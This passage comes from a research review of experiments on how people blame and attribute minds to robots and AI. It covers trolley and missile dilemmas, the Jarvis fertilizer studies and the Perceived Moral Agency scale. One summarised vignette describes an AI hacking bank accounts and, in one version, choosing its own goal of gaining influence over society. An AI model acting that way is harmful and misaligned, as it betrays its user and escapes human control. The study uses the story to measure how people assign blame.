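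This calculation is rough, but something similar happened in the first of the 2016 experiments. Among people who saw a single picture of the agent, average blame was 27.8 for a mechanical robot and 38.7 for a human, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference disappeared when Malle and Scheutz left out the participants who had rejected the robot. They describe those participants' zeros as "spuriously lowering blame for the robot". That is fair if the zeros were a protest against the question, but if they were sincere answers, leaving them out distorted the result.

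Excluding participants who reject the question can also hide differences between machines. In the missile study, the participants who remained blamed the AI and the drone about equally. But far more people had refused to judge the drone than the AI, so across the whole sample the drone probably got less blame.

Removing participants who reject the question can bias even the comparison between humans and robots. Researchers assign participants to the human or the robot story at random so that the two groups will be alike, but they remove people from the robot group only. Suppose people who refuse to blame machines also tend to be more lenient toward humans. The human group keeps its lenient members while the robot group loses many of them, so the robot will seem to attract more blame. Researchers could avoid this by first asking everyone whether a robot can deserve blame and excluding those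 who say no from both groups, although asking might influence the later answers.

The defense is also strongest if participants refuse equally often after either decision. They did in the first 2016 experiment. In the second, 27.6% rejected the blame question when the agent had done nothing, compared with 22.0% when it had acted.

### Agreement and consistency among those who remain

The participants who accepted the question did not agree much either. In the second experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, the standard deviation of blame for a robot that intervened was 33.7. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29, so many people must have answered near the ends of the scale.

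But the answers about a human who intervened were nearly as spread out, with a standard deviation of 32.3. If people share any moral concept, they share a concept of human moral agency, and they still disagreed about the repairman. So the disagreement about the robot may have come mostly from the dilemma. When the agent did nothing, however, answers varied more about the robot (standard deviation 30.0) than about the human (22.2).

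Participants who didn't call the robot's decision wrong still gave it a fair amount of blame. In the third of the 2016 experiments, 18% said it was wrong for the mechanical robot to intervene, yet average blame for intervening was 33.6. Even if all of those 18% had chosen the maximum, everyone else must have averaged about 19.

They did the same for the human, to a greater degree, so the inconsistency isn't specific to robots. Perhaps some of them meant only that the agent had caused a death, as some of the students in the 1995 interviews seem to have meant. Others may have thought the agent made the right choice but had still done something terrible.

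### The effect of question order

Scheutz and Malle tested 199 people on a version of the train story in which the single miner's death is a means of saving the others, because hitting him slows the train. In the original story, his death is a side effect. The human–robot asymmetry disappeared in the new version. More people thought it was wrong to divert the train (36%) than to leave it (16%), whichever agent they judged.

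Each participant then judged the other agent making the same decision. The order mattered:

| Called the decision wrong | Judged first | Judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Robot diverted the train | 33% | 24% |
| Robot did nothing | 18% | 16% |
| Human diverted the train | 39% | 39% |
| Human did nothing | 14% | 35% |

Changing the question order is one of the cleaner ways to test whether people's judgments are stable. A researcher who asked about the human first would conclude that people judge humans more harshly for acting than for doing nothing, with little difference for robots, but asking about the robot first would lead to nearly the opposite conclusion.

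The largest change by far was in judgments of the human, which rose from 14% to 35%. Scheutz and Malle suggest that after reading about a passive robot, people expected better of a person. With about fifty people in each group, that rise is unlikely to be chance, but the fall from 33% to 24% for the robot easily could be. So the study gives little reason to think judgments of robots are less stable than judgments of people. It does show that the comparison between them is unstable, and most of these papers are about that comparison.

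### The effect of appearance

In their 2016 experiments, Malle and Scheutz added drawings to the train story. The text about the "repair robot" stayed the same, but some participants saw a mechanical robot and others a humanoid one. In the first experiment, with 633 participants, people gave the mechanical robot 7.4 points more blame for doing nothing than for acting. They gave the humanoid robot 10.3 points less blame for doing nothing than for acting, much as they did with the human.

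Malle and Scheutz's evidence that a robot's appearance affects how people judge it morally is weaker than their conclusion suggests. In their first experiment, the pattern of judgments for the mechanical robot differed significantly from the pattern for the human, while the humanoid's did not. But the two robots did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.11), which was the comparison that mattered. Malle and Scheutz report that a second experiment, with 941 participants, did not reproduce the asymmetry. In the third, the mechanical robot differed from the human in the expected direction, but not quite significantly.

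Later work also points to an effect of appearance. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* describes two experiments in which people judged moral choices less favorably when the robot making them resembled a human. In the 2016 experiments, a humanoid body made people treat the robot more like a person. These findings can both be true, since the later experiments concern how moral a choice seems and the 2016 experiments concern how blame depends on the choice.

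Even if a robot's appearance affects moral judgments, people may still have a stable concept of moral agency. A participant who sees a humanoid robot may infer that it understands more or has more freedom to choose. The experiments in the two countries suggest that people need such cues. When Komatsu and colleagues asked participants to pick out a picture of the robot they had imagined while reading, their choices varied, and Japanese participants tended to choose more machine-like robots. However, these choices weren't related to their norm or blame judgments.

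### The effect of wording

The 2016 experiments also varied how the action was described. Some participants read that the agent might "switch the train onto the side rail", and others read that it might "direct the train toward the single miner". Both phrases describe the same action. In the first experiment, the human–robot asymmetry appeared with the neutral phrase but not with the one that mentioned the victim.

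In the third experiment of the missile study, Malle and colleagues made a smaller change, removing the word "autonomous" from every mention of the drone except the first. The asymmetry between drone and pilot shrank and was no longer significant. They infer that people saw the "mere" drone as more integrated into the chain of command. But the effect sizes, 0.22 in the first experiment and 0.11 in the third, are close enough that removing the word may have made no difference. If it did, some participants were probably responding sensibly to a hint about who was in control, so this change tests stability less well than the phrase about the miner.

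People's judgments also depend on how a story describes the robot's mind. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, researchers removed mental language from their vignettes and clarified what they meant by moral responsibility. Before the changes, participants rated the human's responsibility and intention higher when an action turned out badly. Afterward, participants gave both humans and robots more credit for good outcomes than for bad ones. Since the researchers changed two things at once, we can't tell which change made the difference. But the result is a reason for caution about vignettes in which a robot "recognizes" danger and "decides" what to do, because those words may be part of why people attribute a mind to it.

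### What held up over many studies

By 2021, the team had a much larger dataset for checking the 2015 findings. Komatsu and colleagues cite a later version of the work by Scheutz and Malle, based on more than 3,000 Americans. People applied the same norms to robots and humans, and blamed them differently only when the agent did nothing. That difference averaged 0.25 standard deviations, which is small.

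In the second experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, participants blamed the robot 0.36 standard deviations more than the human for doing nothing. If we picked one person who had judged the robot and one who had judged the human, the first would have given more blame about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the agent made no difference. The pattern was similar in both countries, though the American result was not significant by itself.

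The tendency to blame the robot more than the human was stronger among people who had said it was permissible to intervene and then learned that the agent had not. They blamed the robot almost 17 points more. Komatsu and colleagues treat these people as having seen a norm violated. That goes slightly too far, because someone can think intervening is permissible without thinking it is required.

In 2025, the team brought together 13 studies in *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma*, published in the journal *Cognition*. Bonnefon's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI* groups it with a paper on euthanasia decisions. Both papers examine when people judge humans and machines differently for the same decision, and together they report over 20 studies. The need for so many studies suggests that people have no firm general rule for blaming robots, since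 such a rule should have taken fewer studies to find.

The remaining asymmetry may mainly reflect how people excuse other people, rather than how they judge robots. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people are less harsh on a human who does nothing because they understand why a person would hesitate to kill someone. People may not extend the same sympathy to a robot.

The missile study complicates this explanation because the asymmetry there was reversed. Participants overwhelmingly wanted the strike to go ahead, and the human pilot got relatively more blame for canceling it than the machines did. Sympathy with a person who can't bring himself to kill a child should have given him relatively less. Malle and colleagues instead point to the chain of command. The pilot's superiors had approved the strike, which excused launching it but not canceling it, whereas people may have seen the machines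 as more independent.

They tested this by giving the pilot full authority to decide. The extra blame for canceling fell from more than 20 points to 8.5, which fits the explanation but narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). Both explanations are plausible for their own stories, but we can't tell in advance which will apply, so we can't predict how people would judge a robot in a new dilemma.

### Whether people hold machines to different values

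Maninger and Shank (2022) found another pattern when they compared violations by humans with the same violations by artificial agents across several types of moral concern, including harm, oppression and subversion. People blamed the artificial agents less for every type. They were also more likely to say that the artificial agent had done nothing wrong, or had done a different kind of wrong, and less likely to see its behavior as oppression or subversion.

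That last result suggests that participants sometimes understood the act differently when a machine performed it. A human manager who humiliates a subordinate may be abusing power, but a program that produces the same words may not seem to have power to abuse. Maninger and Shank also found that blame for artificial agents depended more on the agent's ability and intention for every type except harm. This suggests some internal consistency, since people seem to have been checking whether the machine had the capacities that blame requires.

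Studies of the trolley problem disagree as well. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* contrasts the 2015 results with an earlier study by Komatsu that found no difference between humans and robots. According to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, people in one of the paper's own experiments blamed an AI more than a human for sacrificing one person to save others, the reverse of the 2015 finding. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people blamed the agent that broke a norm, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study in the United States, Japan and Germany, describes the evidence as mixed and strongly dependent on context.

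Some of these conflicts could come from exclusion rules. A team that keeps everyone will tend to find less blame for machines than a team that drops the people who reject the question, even if their participants think alike. Differences in the stories and machines must account for some of the rest.

This matters for what Kneer and Viehoff (2025) call an agent-type value fork, the idea that people apply different moral values to machines than to humans. People might expect a machine to save the greater number even when they would forgive a human for refusing. This would be coherent, since we also expect different things of surgeons and bystanders but use the same concept of blame for both.

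The dilemma studies give some support to the critics who questioned the premise of the value fork in 2026. According to the 2015 paper's subtitle, people apply different moral norms to humans and robots. But in Komatsu and colleagues' reanalysis of its first experiment, 73.5% thought it permissible for the robot to divert the train and 65.4% for the human, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of 127. The missile study found practically no difference in whether people thought the agent should launch, with 83.1% saying so for the AI, 80.0% for the drone and 83.0% for the pilot. Americans, at least, seem to treat humans and robots differently mostly in how they assign blame.

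The best evidence in these studies that people judge robots and humans differently comes from Japan. In the second experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, 50.6% of the Japanese participants thought it permissible for the robot to open the chute, but only 39.7% thought so for the human. The Americans made no such distinction (54.8% for the robot and 56.8% for the human). The Japanese also credited robots with more feeling and more capacity for thought and self-control than the Americans did, but these beliefs did not predict either this difference or the lower refusal rate among the Japanese.

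## Experiments on whether people think a robot can be reckless or have a guilty mind

How much we blame someone usually depends on their state of mind. A person who poisons a well on purpose deserves more blame than one who dumps waste nearby knowing that it might leak, and a person who couldn't have known about the leak may deserve none. Lawyers call the mental part of an offense *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". It covers intention, knowledge and recklessness. Recklessness means knowing that an action carries a substantial risk of harm and doing it anyway.

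If people have a coherent concept of robot moral agency, the blame they assign a robot should depend in the same way on the mental states they attribute to it. Moral dilemmas test this poorly because people disagree about whether to divert a train even when a human makes the decision. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested a more ordinary wrong, in which an agent risks other people's health to grow more potatoes.

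### A robot that pollutes the groundwater

They told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. The story varied in three ways:

- Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions".
- Jarvis knew about the pollution or did not.
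- In a dry season many people nearby became seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody did.

Each participant read one of the twelve versions and rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, whether Jarvis knew the groundwater would be polluted, and whether Jarvis wanted to pollute it.

Blame depended far more on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution than on whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. With the other factors set aside, knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, and the type of agent for about 4%. Participants judged the action about equally wrong for all three agents and credited them with similar knowledge and desire. When the robot knew about the pollution, the average blame rating for the robot was above the midpoint of the scale.

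On average, then, people applied the same rule to the robot as to the human. It is less clear how consistently each person applied it. Among the 181 people who judged the robot, blame and attributed knowledge had a correlation of 0.57. But some of these people had read that Jarvis knew and others that he didn't, and the first group gave higher ratings on both questions. That difference alone would produce a correlation, even if, among people who read the same story, those who credited the robot with more knowledge didn't blame it more.

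The ratings of mental states also don't explain why the robot got less blame than the human and the company in three of the four combinations of knowledge and outcome, since people credited it with roughly as much knowledge and desire. They may have thought that blame requires something else that the robot lacked, such as free choice or the capacity to feel guilt. That would make their answers consistent, but Stuart and Kneer didn't ask about it.

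### Less blame when people fell ill

People tend to blame a human more when a risk turns out badly, even though luck decides the outcome. Stuart and Kneer found the reverse for the robot, which got less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did. They call this the inverse outcome effect. The difference was just significant when the robot had known about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not quite significant when it hadn't (p = 0.078).

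They suggest that participants were trying to close a responsibility gap, which arises when an autonomous machine does harm that no human seems to have intended, foreseen or controlled. When people are ill, somebody should answer for it, so participants may play down the robot's guilt to keep the search for a responsible human going. If nobody is ill, there is no harm to answer for, and participants have no such reason to avoid blaming the robot.

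Another explanation is that people thought the robot knew less, which would make it consistent to blame it less. When the story said that Jarvis knew about the pollution and that people fell ill, participants agreed less that Jarvis knew if Jarvis was a robot than if Jarvis was human (p = 0.027). This difference didn't appear when nobody fell ill. But whether people fell ill depended on the weather, which can't change what the robot knew when it spread the fertilizer. Participants may have first decided that the robot wasn't the right one to blame and then adjusted their view of its knowledge to match.

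A minority of participants could also have produced the effect. Unlike Malle's team, Stuart and Kneer kept participants who reject the idea of blaming a machine. About 45 people read each version of the robot story. If the serious illness led five of them to blame the company because the robot is only a machine, and so to answer 1 instead of 5, the average would fall by more than 0.4 points even if everyone else's answers stayed the same.

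Or the finding may have been due to chance. The same two researchers later ran a similar experiment, described below, in which 347 people judged a robot, and the outcome had no detectable effect on how much they blamed it (p = 0.42). *The AI Double Standard* (2024) also contrasts the finding with several studies in which people blamed AIs more than humans for moral harm. The two fertilizer experiments support the weaker claim that a bad outcome doesn't raise blame for a robot the way it often does for a person.

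### What a robot has to understand to be reckless

A toaster can't be reckless, but a teenager playing with matches can. Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, wanted to know where between the two people would place a robot. Jarvis was now always a robot and always aware of a 20% probability that the fertilizer would pollute the groundwater. He used it anyway. What varied, apart from the outcome, was how much he could understand:

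- The unsophisticated robot had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health.
- The semi-sophisticated robot had those two concepts as well. It could also converse, and it formed and tested hypotheses about what people were thinking, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind.
- The sophisticated robot could do all this and had something like emotions. It learned "distress", for instance, by associating it with a low battery or an overheating motor.

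Participants rated whether Jarvis knew that the fertilizer would put people's health at risk, as the measure of recklessness. They also rated how wrong it was for him to use the fertilizer and how much he was to blame, then answered similar questions about the company that owned him.

Participants considered the unsophisticated robot much less reckless than the other two and blamed it much less. Their answers to both questions did not differ detectably between the semi-sophisticated robot and the sophisticated one, which also had emotions. This is some of the better evidence for internal consistency, because nobody told participants whether Jarvis knew about the danger to health. On average, they worked out for themselves that a robot without the concept of human health can't know that it is endangering anyone's health, and they blamed it less for that reason.

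The finding that emotions had no effect is harder to interpret. Anyone who thinks, as Himma does, that blame requires feeling should have treated the sophisticated robot differently. But participants may not have accepted that an overheating motor amounts to distress.

Kneer and Stuart conclude that theory of mind is the threshold for blame. Their design can't establish that, because the semi-sophisticated robot gained the concepts of pollution and health, the ability to converse, and theory of mind all at once, and the concepts alone might have been enough. Including a robot that understood pollution and health but lacked theory of mind would have shown whether theory of mind was necessary.

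People judged the action about equally wrong for all three robots. Kneer and Stuart find this curious because only actions can be wrong and an action needs an agent. It may be less odd than it looks, since people can consistently apply a norm to a robot without blaming it. But in their other experiment, people judged the action less wrong when it was done in ignorance, and that difference does need explaining. Perhaps ignorance made no difference here because even the unsophisticated robot knew that it might pollute the water.

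### Whether blame moves from the company to the robot

People considered the company more reckless and more in the wrong when it used the unsophisticated robot than when it used a more capable one. They also tended to blame the company more, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Kneer and Stuart see a risk that companies could escape blame by using machines that seem to have minds.

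That may be right, but the ratings can be read another way. Putting a robot that has no concept of human health in charge of fertilizer is careless. Participants could have blamed the company more for that carelessness without shifting any blame from the robot, just as we blame parents more for leaving a toddler with matches than for leaving a sixteen-year-old with them.

Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes a study with a similar result. Participants who saw an AI as having a more human-like mind blamed it more, and they gave the company less blame when distributing it among the parties. If the total amount of blame was fixed, though, giving more to the AI necessarily meant giving less to another party.

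In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. About 160 people each read one of three versions and rated both the AI and its user from 0 to 100.

| | User ordered the hacking | User asked only for money | AI chose its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for the AI | 47.4 | 73.7 | 73.2 |
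| How far the AI could foresee the outcome | 51.9 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Blame for the user | 86.7 | 49.7 | 49.4 |

Blame for the user fell by 37 points when the AI chose the method. But ordering a theft is much worse than asking an AI to make money, so again the user's own conduct could explain most of the change. The other comparison avoids this problem because the user did nothing wrong in either version. When the AI also chose its own goal (more influence over society), neither its blame nor the user's changed noticeably.

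People blamed the AI more when they thought it had more foresight, as we would expect if they had a coherent concept of robot moral agency. But they rated its foresight 17 points lower when it hacked accounts under orders than when it thought of hacking by itself, even though it was equally able to foresee that people would lose money. Perhaps they pictured a simpler machine when it only followed instructions. Or they may have excused the AI first and then lowered their foresight ratings to match, as people may have done with the robot's knowledge after the dry season. A match between blame and perceived mental states therefore doesn't prove that people based the blame on those mental states.

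Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles of human and AI. People judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both had done the same thing.

### Whether people mean it literally

All of this assumes that people who agree that Jarvis "knew" mean it literally. We also say that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes when its indicator comes on. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. He thinks we can do this successfully without settling whether it really has them.

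Stuart and Kneer suspected that the intentional stance leads people to blame robots, and they considered two ways this could happen. People may start blaming a robot without noticing, and on reflection would take back their claim that it knew something. Or they may come to believe that the robot really knows.

Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, distinguishes more possibilities. If John says that the robot NAO believes an object is an apple, he might mean at least four things.

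- *Literal belief*: NAO really has this belief.
- *A technical sense*: NAO has no beliefs, but its object detector has produced the output "apple". An engineer might talk this way.
- *Shorthand*: John takes no view on whether NAO has beliefs. He supposes that it does because this helps him explain and predict what it does.
- *Pretence*: John is playing with a child, and in their story NAO is a friend who has beliefs. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, propose a theory of this kind for how people interact with social robots in general.

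John uses the same words in each case, and he would give the same answer on a questionnaire. Datteri complains that researchers often infer what people believe about robots too directly from what people say or which boxes they tick.

### Offering people other words

Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people are speaking loosely when they say a robot knows something. After the main questions, they showed participants the story again and asked how far they agreed with four statements: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information that he would, and that he was aware that he would. The wording made little difference, and no more for the robot than for the other agents. If people had been speaking loosely about the robot, they should have preferred the quotation marks or "had information" for the robot but not for the human.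 Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really do attribute knowledge to robots.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants rated every statement rather than choosing between them. Anyone who knows something also has information about it, so participants should have agreed with both statements if they took "knew" literally, and could also have agreed with both if they took it loosely.

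The quotation marks may not have worked either. Putting "knew" in quotation marks suggests that the human employee didn't really know about the pollution. He did know, so participants who noticed this should have rejected the statement. But across the whole sample, ratings of the two wordings had a correlation of 0.97, so most participants probably ignored the punctuation.

Asking people to choose from a list puts more pressure on them, but the result then depends on which options the list includes. In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma describes a dispute about Jimmy, a simple robot with a camera that moves colored boxes. Sytsma and Machery had found that most people say that Jimmy sees red but does not feel pain. Fiala, Arico and Nichols suspected that people said "sees" only because they had no other way to report that Jimmy had registered the color. They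 let people select any statements that seemed right, including that Jimmy "detected green", "saw green" or "located the green box". Only 28% selected "saw green", compared with 57% for a human called Timmy.

That result supports the non-literal reading less than it seems to, because only half of the participants said that Timmy, an ordinary student who had picked out the green box, had detected green. Something about the list was putting people off. Sytsma repeated the test with more people, and 42% said the robot "saw blue". Changing the wording to "saw the blue box" raised this to just over half. It rose again when "saw" came first on the list, and again when Sytsma removed "detected".

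Sytsma concludes that people are generally willing to say that a simple robot sees. The last increase also fits the suspicion of Fiala and colleagues, since some people may have used "saw" to mean "detected" once "detected" was no longer an option (though "located" and "identified" still were). Either way, the share of people who said the robot saw rose from about a quarter to a majority without any change in what the robot did, so these answers do poorly on the stability test.

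### Asking people directly

In a pilot study reported in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues, 2026), 66 people in Sweden chose which of three positions on robots' thoughts and intentions was closest to their own.

| | Robots have or can have them | They don't or can't | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's robots | 4.5% | 71.2% | 24.2% |
| Robots in principle | 18.2% | 51.5% | 30.3% |

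Stuart and Kneer's participants agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution, which seems to conflict with the finding that most people deny that today's robots have thoughts. The participants may have been speaking loosely, but both results can be right even if everyone was speaking literally. Jarvis is fictional and more capable than the robots most people have met. Some participants had also just read the words "Jarvis knows this", so by agreeing they may only have shown that they had read the story.

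Most of the Swedish participants kept their position on robots, but they disagreed with one another. After rating fifteen claims about minds and thinking, such as whether insects can think, 60 of the 66 chose the same position on robots in principle as before, though they may have remembered their earlier answer. Two participants picked at random would have had only about a 38% chance of agreeing, not much above the minimum of about 32% for three options. Some of the disagreement may be about the word "thinking", since those who said that today's robots have thoughts pointed out that it depends on the definition.

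### Noh's argument for a literal reading

Noh (2023), in *Interpreting Ordinary Uses of Psychological and Moral Terms in the AI*, argues by elimination that we should take some of what people say literally when they describe AI in psychological and moral terms, but takes no position on whether it is true.

Noh considers three non-literal readings of what people say about robots' minds. On the technical view, "the robot feels pain" means something like "its program will make it behave as if it feels pain". On the habit view, people unconsciously follow social habits they learned with other humans. On the emotion view, they express their own empathy. Noh argues that none of these fits the experiments on words for agency, such as "believe", "know" and "decide", and concludes that people apply these words to robots in much the same sense as to humans. Noh accepts the emotion view for cases where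 people attribute emotions to robots or claim that robots shouldn't be harmed.

The recklessness experiment supports Noh against the habit view. If people were only following a habit of speech, they would have said that Jarvis "knew" about the danger whatever concepts he had, but participants said this much less of the robot that had no concept of health. The experiment doesn't exclude the technical view, because an engineer who uses "knew" to mean only that the software represents the risk would also say that the unsophisticated robot didn't know.

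An argument by elimination also has to cover every alternative explanation, and Noh's leaves out shorthand and pretence as Datteri describes them. People could give careful, consistent answers while doing either. For example, a reader can work out exactly what Sherlock Holmes knew about a murder without believing that Holmes existed.

### What a blame score means on each reading

Suppose a participant agrees that the robot knew about the danger and rates its blame at 6 out of 7. The conclusions we can draw from these answers depend on whether the participant meant them literally.

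| Reading | What "the robot knew" means | What the 6 tells us |
|---|---|---|
| Literal belief | It knew, as a person would | The participant thinks the robot itself deserves a lot of blame |
| Technical sense | Its software represented the risk | Either that representing the risk is enough for blame, or only that the system performed badly |
| Shorthand | It helps to suppose that it knew | Treating the robot as a culprit makes sense of the story, though the participant might not stand by this in a real case |
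| Pretence | It knew, in the story | The character deserves blame, which says little about real robots |

A participant who uses "knew" in the technical sense can still sincerely blame the robot, because someone with a functionalist conception of moral agency may think that a robot needs only the right kind of internal state to be at fault. A participant can also believe that the robot literally knew and, by "blame", mean only that it caused the harm, as some of the students in 1995 seem to have done.

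People are most likely to stop calling a robot reckless when something depends on the answer if they meant the word only as shorthand. A person might call Jarvis reckless in a survey but refuse to do so on a jury that has to decide who pays. The inverse outcome effect, if it is real, may be a mild case of this, in which people were more careful about how they described the robot when the story had victims.

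Researchers could find out how much these differences matter by asking the same people both Thellman and colleagues' question and the blame question about the same robot. If people who deny that the robot has genuine thoughts blame it as much as people who say it has them, the first group's blame doesn't rest on a literal belief that the robot has a guilty mind.

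## The Perceived Moral Agency scale and rival questionnaires

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers wrote questions to fit their own story, which makes results hard to compare even when two teams use the same words. Psychologists usually deal with this by building a scale, a fixed set of questions that other researchers can reuse and whose answers combine into a score. In 2019, the communication researcher Jaime Banks published one for machines, the Perceived Moral Agency scale. Other teams have since adapted it or written rivals.

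The statistics researchers report for a scale mostly don't show that people understand its questions in roughly the same way, even if the numbers can seem to.

### How psychologists build a scale

Researchers start a questionnaire by writing a pool of statements, called items, that seem relevant to what they want to measure. For shyness, they might write forty items such as "I avoid parties" and ask a few hundred people how much they agree with each.

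The researcher then uses factor analysis to find groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If people who say they avoid parties also tend to say they dread phone calls, both answers may reflect one underlying tendency, called a factor. An item's loading is the strength of its link to the factor. The researcher drops items with weak loadings and ideally checks the grouping on a second sample.

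Next they calculate the scale's reliability, usually with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items whose answers have an average correlation of *r*,

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Alpha rises with both the number of items and the average correlation between them. If that correlation is only 0.3, alpha is 0.46 for two items, 0.72 for six and 0.81 for ten. Researchers commonly accept anything above about 0.7.

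The last step is validation, which means showing that the scores measure what they are meant to measure. Researchers might check that people who score high on a shyness questionnaire speak less at a party. This is harder for moral agency, because nobody has an independent way to observe how much moral agency a person sees in a robot.

### What a high alpha proves

A high alpha shows that people who rate one item highly tend to rate the others highly too. It doesn't show that people agree with one another, and it can even depend on their disagreement.

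Suppose 100 people rate one robot on six items about morality, from 1 to 5. Fifty think being moral means following rules, which this robot does, so they answer 5 every time. The other fifty think it takes a conscience, and they answer 1 every time. The items correlate perfectly and alpha is 1, the highest possible value, even though the two groups disagree about the robot and the meaning of the items. If all 100 people had answered 4 to every item, they would have agreed completely, but alpha would have been undefined, because it requires differences between people.

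A low alpha would be evidence against a shared concept, because it would suggest that even individual people don't connect the items with one another. The moral agency scales have high alphas, mostly between 0.8 and 0.95, but alphas would also be high if people held two rival concepts.

### Banks's two factors

The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)*, an entry in an online catalog of questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction, summarizes how Banks built the scale. Banks set out to measure how far people attribute "agency and/or morality" to a machine. The final version has ten items in two factors:

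- *Morality* has six items, which cover both moral reasoning and moral intuition.
- *Dependency* has four items, which cover reliance on programming or other human control. The more people agree with them, the less agency they are taken to see in the machine.

The catalog rates scales on thirteen criteria, and Banks's meets eleven. It misses the other two because Banks had fewer than ten respondents per item in the original pool and did not report every item's loading. With few respondents per item, chance correlations can affect which items are grouped together. Banks tested the grouping again, which makes this less of a worry.

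The ten items split into two factors because people's views about the robot's morality varied partly independently of their views about its dependence on its programming. Himma and Johnson both think that a moral agent must be the source of its own actions. If most people thought so too, those who saw a robot as wholly dependent on its programming should also have denied that it had any morality, and we might expect all ten items to form one factor.

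However, the dependency items may form a separate factor just because they are all worded in reverse. People often answer reversed items differently because they misread them or tend to agree with whatever they are shown.

A more recent study suggests that wording doesn't fully explain why ratings of agency and morality diverge. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, surveyed 758 people in Malaysia, about 94% of them university students. Participants imagined asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT for advice on moral dilemmas, for example about abortion or a conflict between religion and a personal choice. The researchers reworded Banks's dependency items as positive statements about the chatbot's ability to reason, decide and pursue goals by itself. The estimated correlation between agency and morality was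 still only about 0.51 after allowing for measurement error, so many participants must have rated a chatbot considerably higher on one than on the other.

### Whether being programmed rules out agency

Measuring agency by its absence has some appeal, because people often deny that a machine is an agent by saying it only does what it is programmed to do. Some participants in the moral dilemma experiments did this.

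But the scoring assumes that the more a machine depends on its programming, the less of an agent it is, and not everyone accepts this. In the 1995 interviews, one student said a computer decides by following its algorithm, and another said the programmer had already made the decisions. Both would have agreed with a dependency item and so given the computer a low agency score, although only the second denied that the computer decides anything.

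Liew and colleagues' reworded items would have given these two students different scores, but the new items aren't simply Banks's items reversed. The table shows how four people might score on each version.

| What the person thinks | Agency score on reversed items | Agency score on positive items |
|---|---|---|
| It follows its program, and that is a way of deciding | Low | High |
| It follows its program, so the programmer decides | Low | Low |
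| Nobody programmed its answers, but it has no aims of its own | High | Low |
| It acts on its own aims | High | High |

It is natural to take the third view of a language model, because it learns from data. In 2019, fewer people would have had such a machine in mind. A change in average dependency scores since then could therefore reflect a change in how machines work, even if people's idea of agency stayed the same.

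It would be clearer to ask separately how far the programming determines what the robot does and whether a choice that comes from a program can be the robot's own.

### Moral capacity or good behavior

A driver who kills two people to save himself is as much a moral agent as one who sacrifices himself for them. We can blame the first driver only because he could tell right from wrong. A scale that measures moral agency should therefore give both drivers about the same score.

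Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, ran an experiment that lets us check this. They told 269 people in China about a car that loses control on a cliff road after another car hits it. The car that lost control can stay on course and kill two pedestrians, or turn off the cliff and kill its driver. Either the human driver or an autonomous driving system makes the choice. After learning what happened, participants answered Banks's six morality items on a scale from 1 to 5.

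| Average score | Driver lived, two pedestrians died | Driver died, pedestrians lived |
|---|---|---|
| AI chose | 2.80 | 3.30 |
| Human chose | 2.68 | 4.34 |

The human who saved himself scored 1.66 points lower than the one who sacrificed himself, and no higher than the AI that made the same choice. Participants probably used the items to express disapproval, since taken literally, the scores would mean that they saw no more moral agency in an experienced adult driver than in software.

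A more charitable explanation for the change in the AI's score is that we judge whether a machine understands right and wrong largely by what it does, so running over two people is some evidence that it doesn't. But the human's score changed more than three times as much, even though participants already knew that ordinary adults have a moral sense.

In the other experiment, with 254 participants, the car had to hit either one pedestrian or two. The human scored about a third of a point higher than the AI, whichever choice they made. But the choice affected scores much more than whether a human or an AI made it. With the other factors set aside, the choice accounted for about 23% of the variation in scores, and the type of decision-maker for about 5%.

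*The AI Double Standard* provides more evidence that Banks's scale measures good behavior. Participants rated how likely an assistant was to do various good and bad things and also completed Banks's scale. For a chatbot, scores on Banks's scale correlated at 0.65 with the ratings for good acts and at −0.56 with the ratings for bad acts. The figures for a human assistant were almost the same. The researchers cite these correlations in support of their own measure. But doing wrong takes moral agency just as doing right does, so scores on a measure of moral agency should not fall as expected wrongdoing rises. Similarly, Liew and colleagues found that people who liked a chatbot more rated it as more moral but saw no more agency in it.

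Dong and colleagues also left out the dependency items, partly because they think AI still lacks free will. That belief is a reason to expect low scores, but it doesn't justify dropping the items, because the scale is meant to measure how people see a machine rather than what it is really like. Their measure of "perceived moral agency" therefore covers only the morality half of Banks's scale, the half that seems to depend most on approval.

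### Whether a scale works the same way for people and machines

Banks designed the scale for humans as well as machines. To compare their scores, we need measurement invariance, which means that the scale measures the same thing in the same way for both. A standard model treats a person's answer to an item as

answer = τ + λ × (underlying view) + error.

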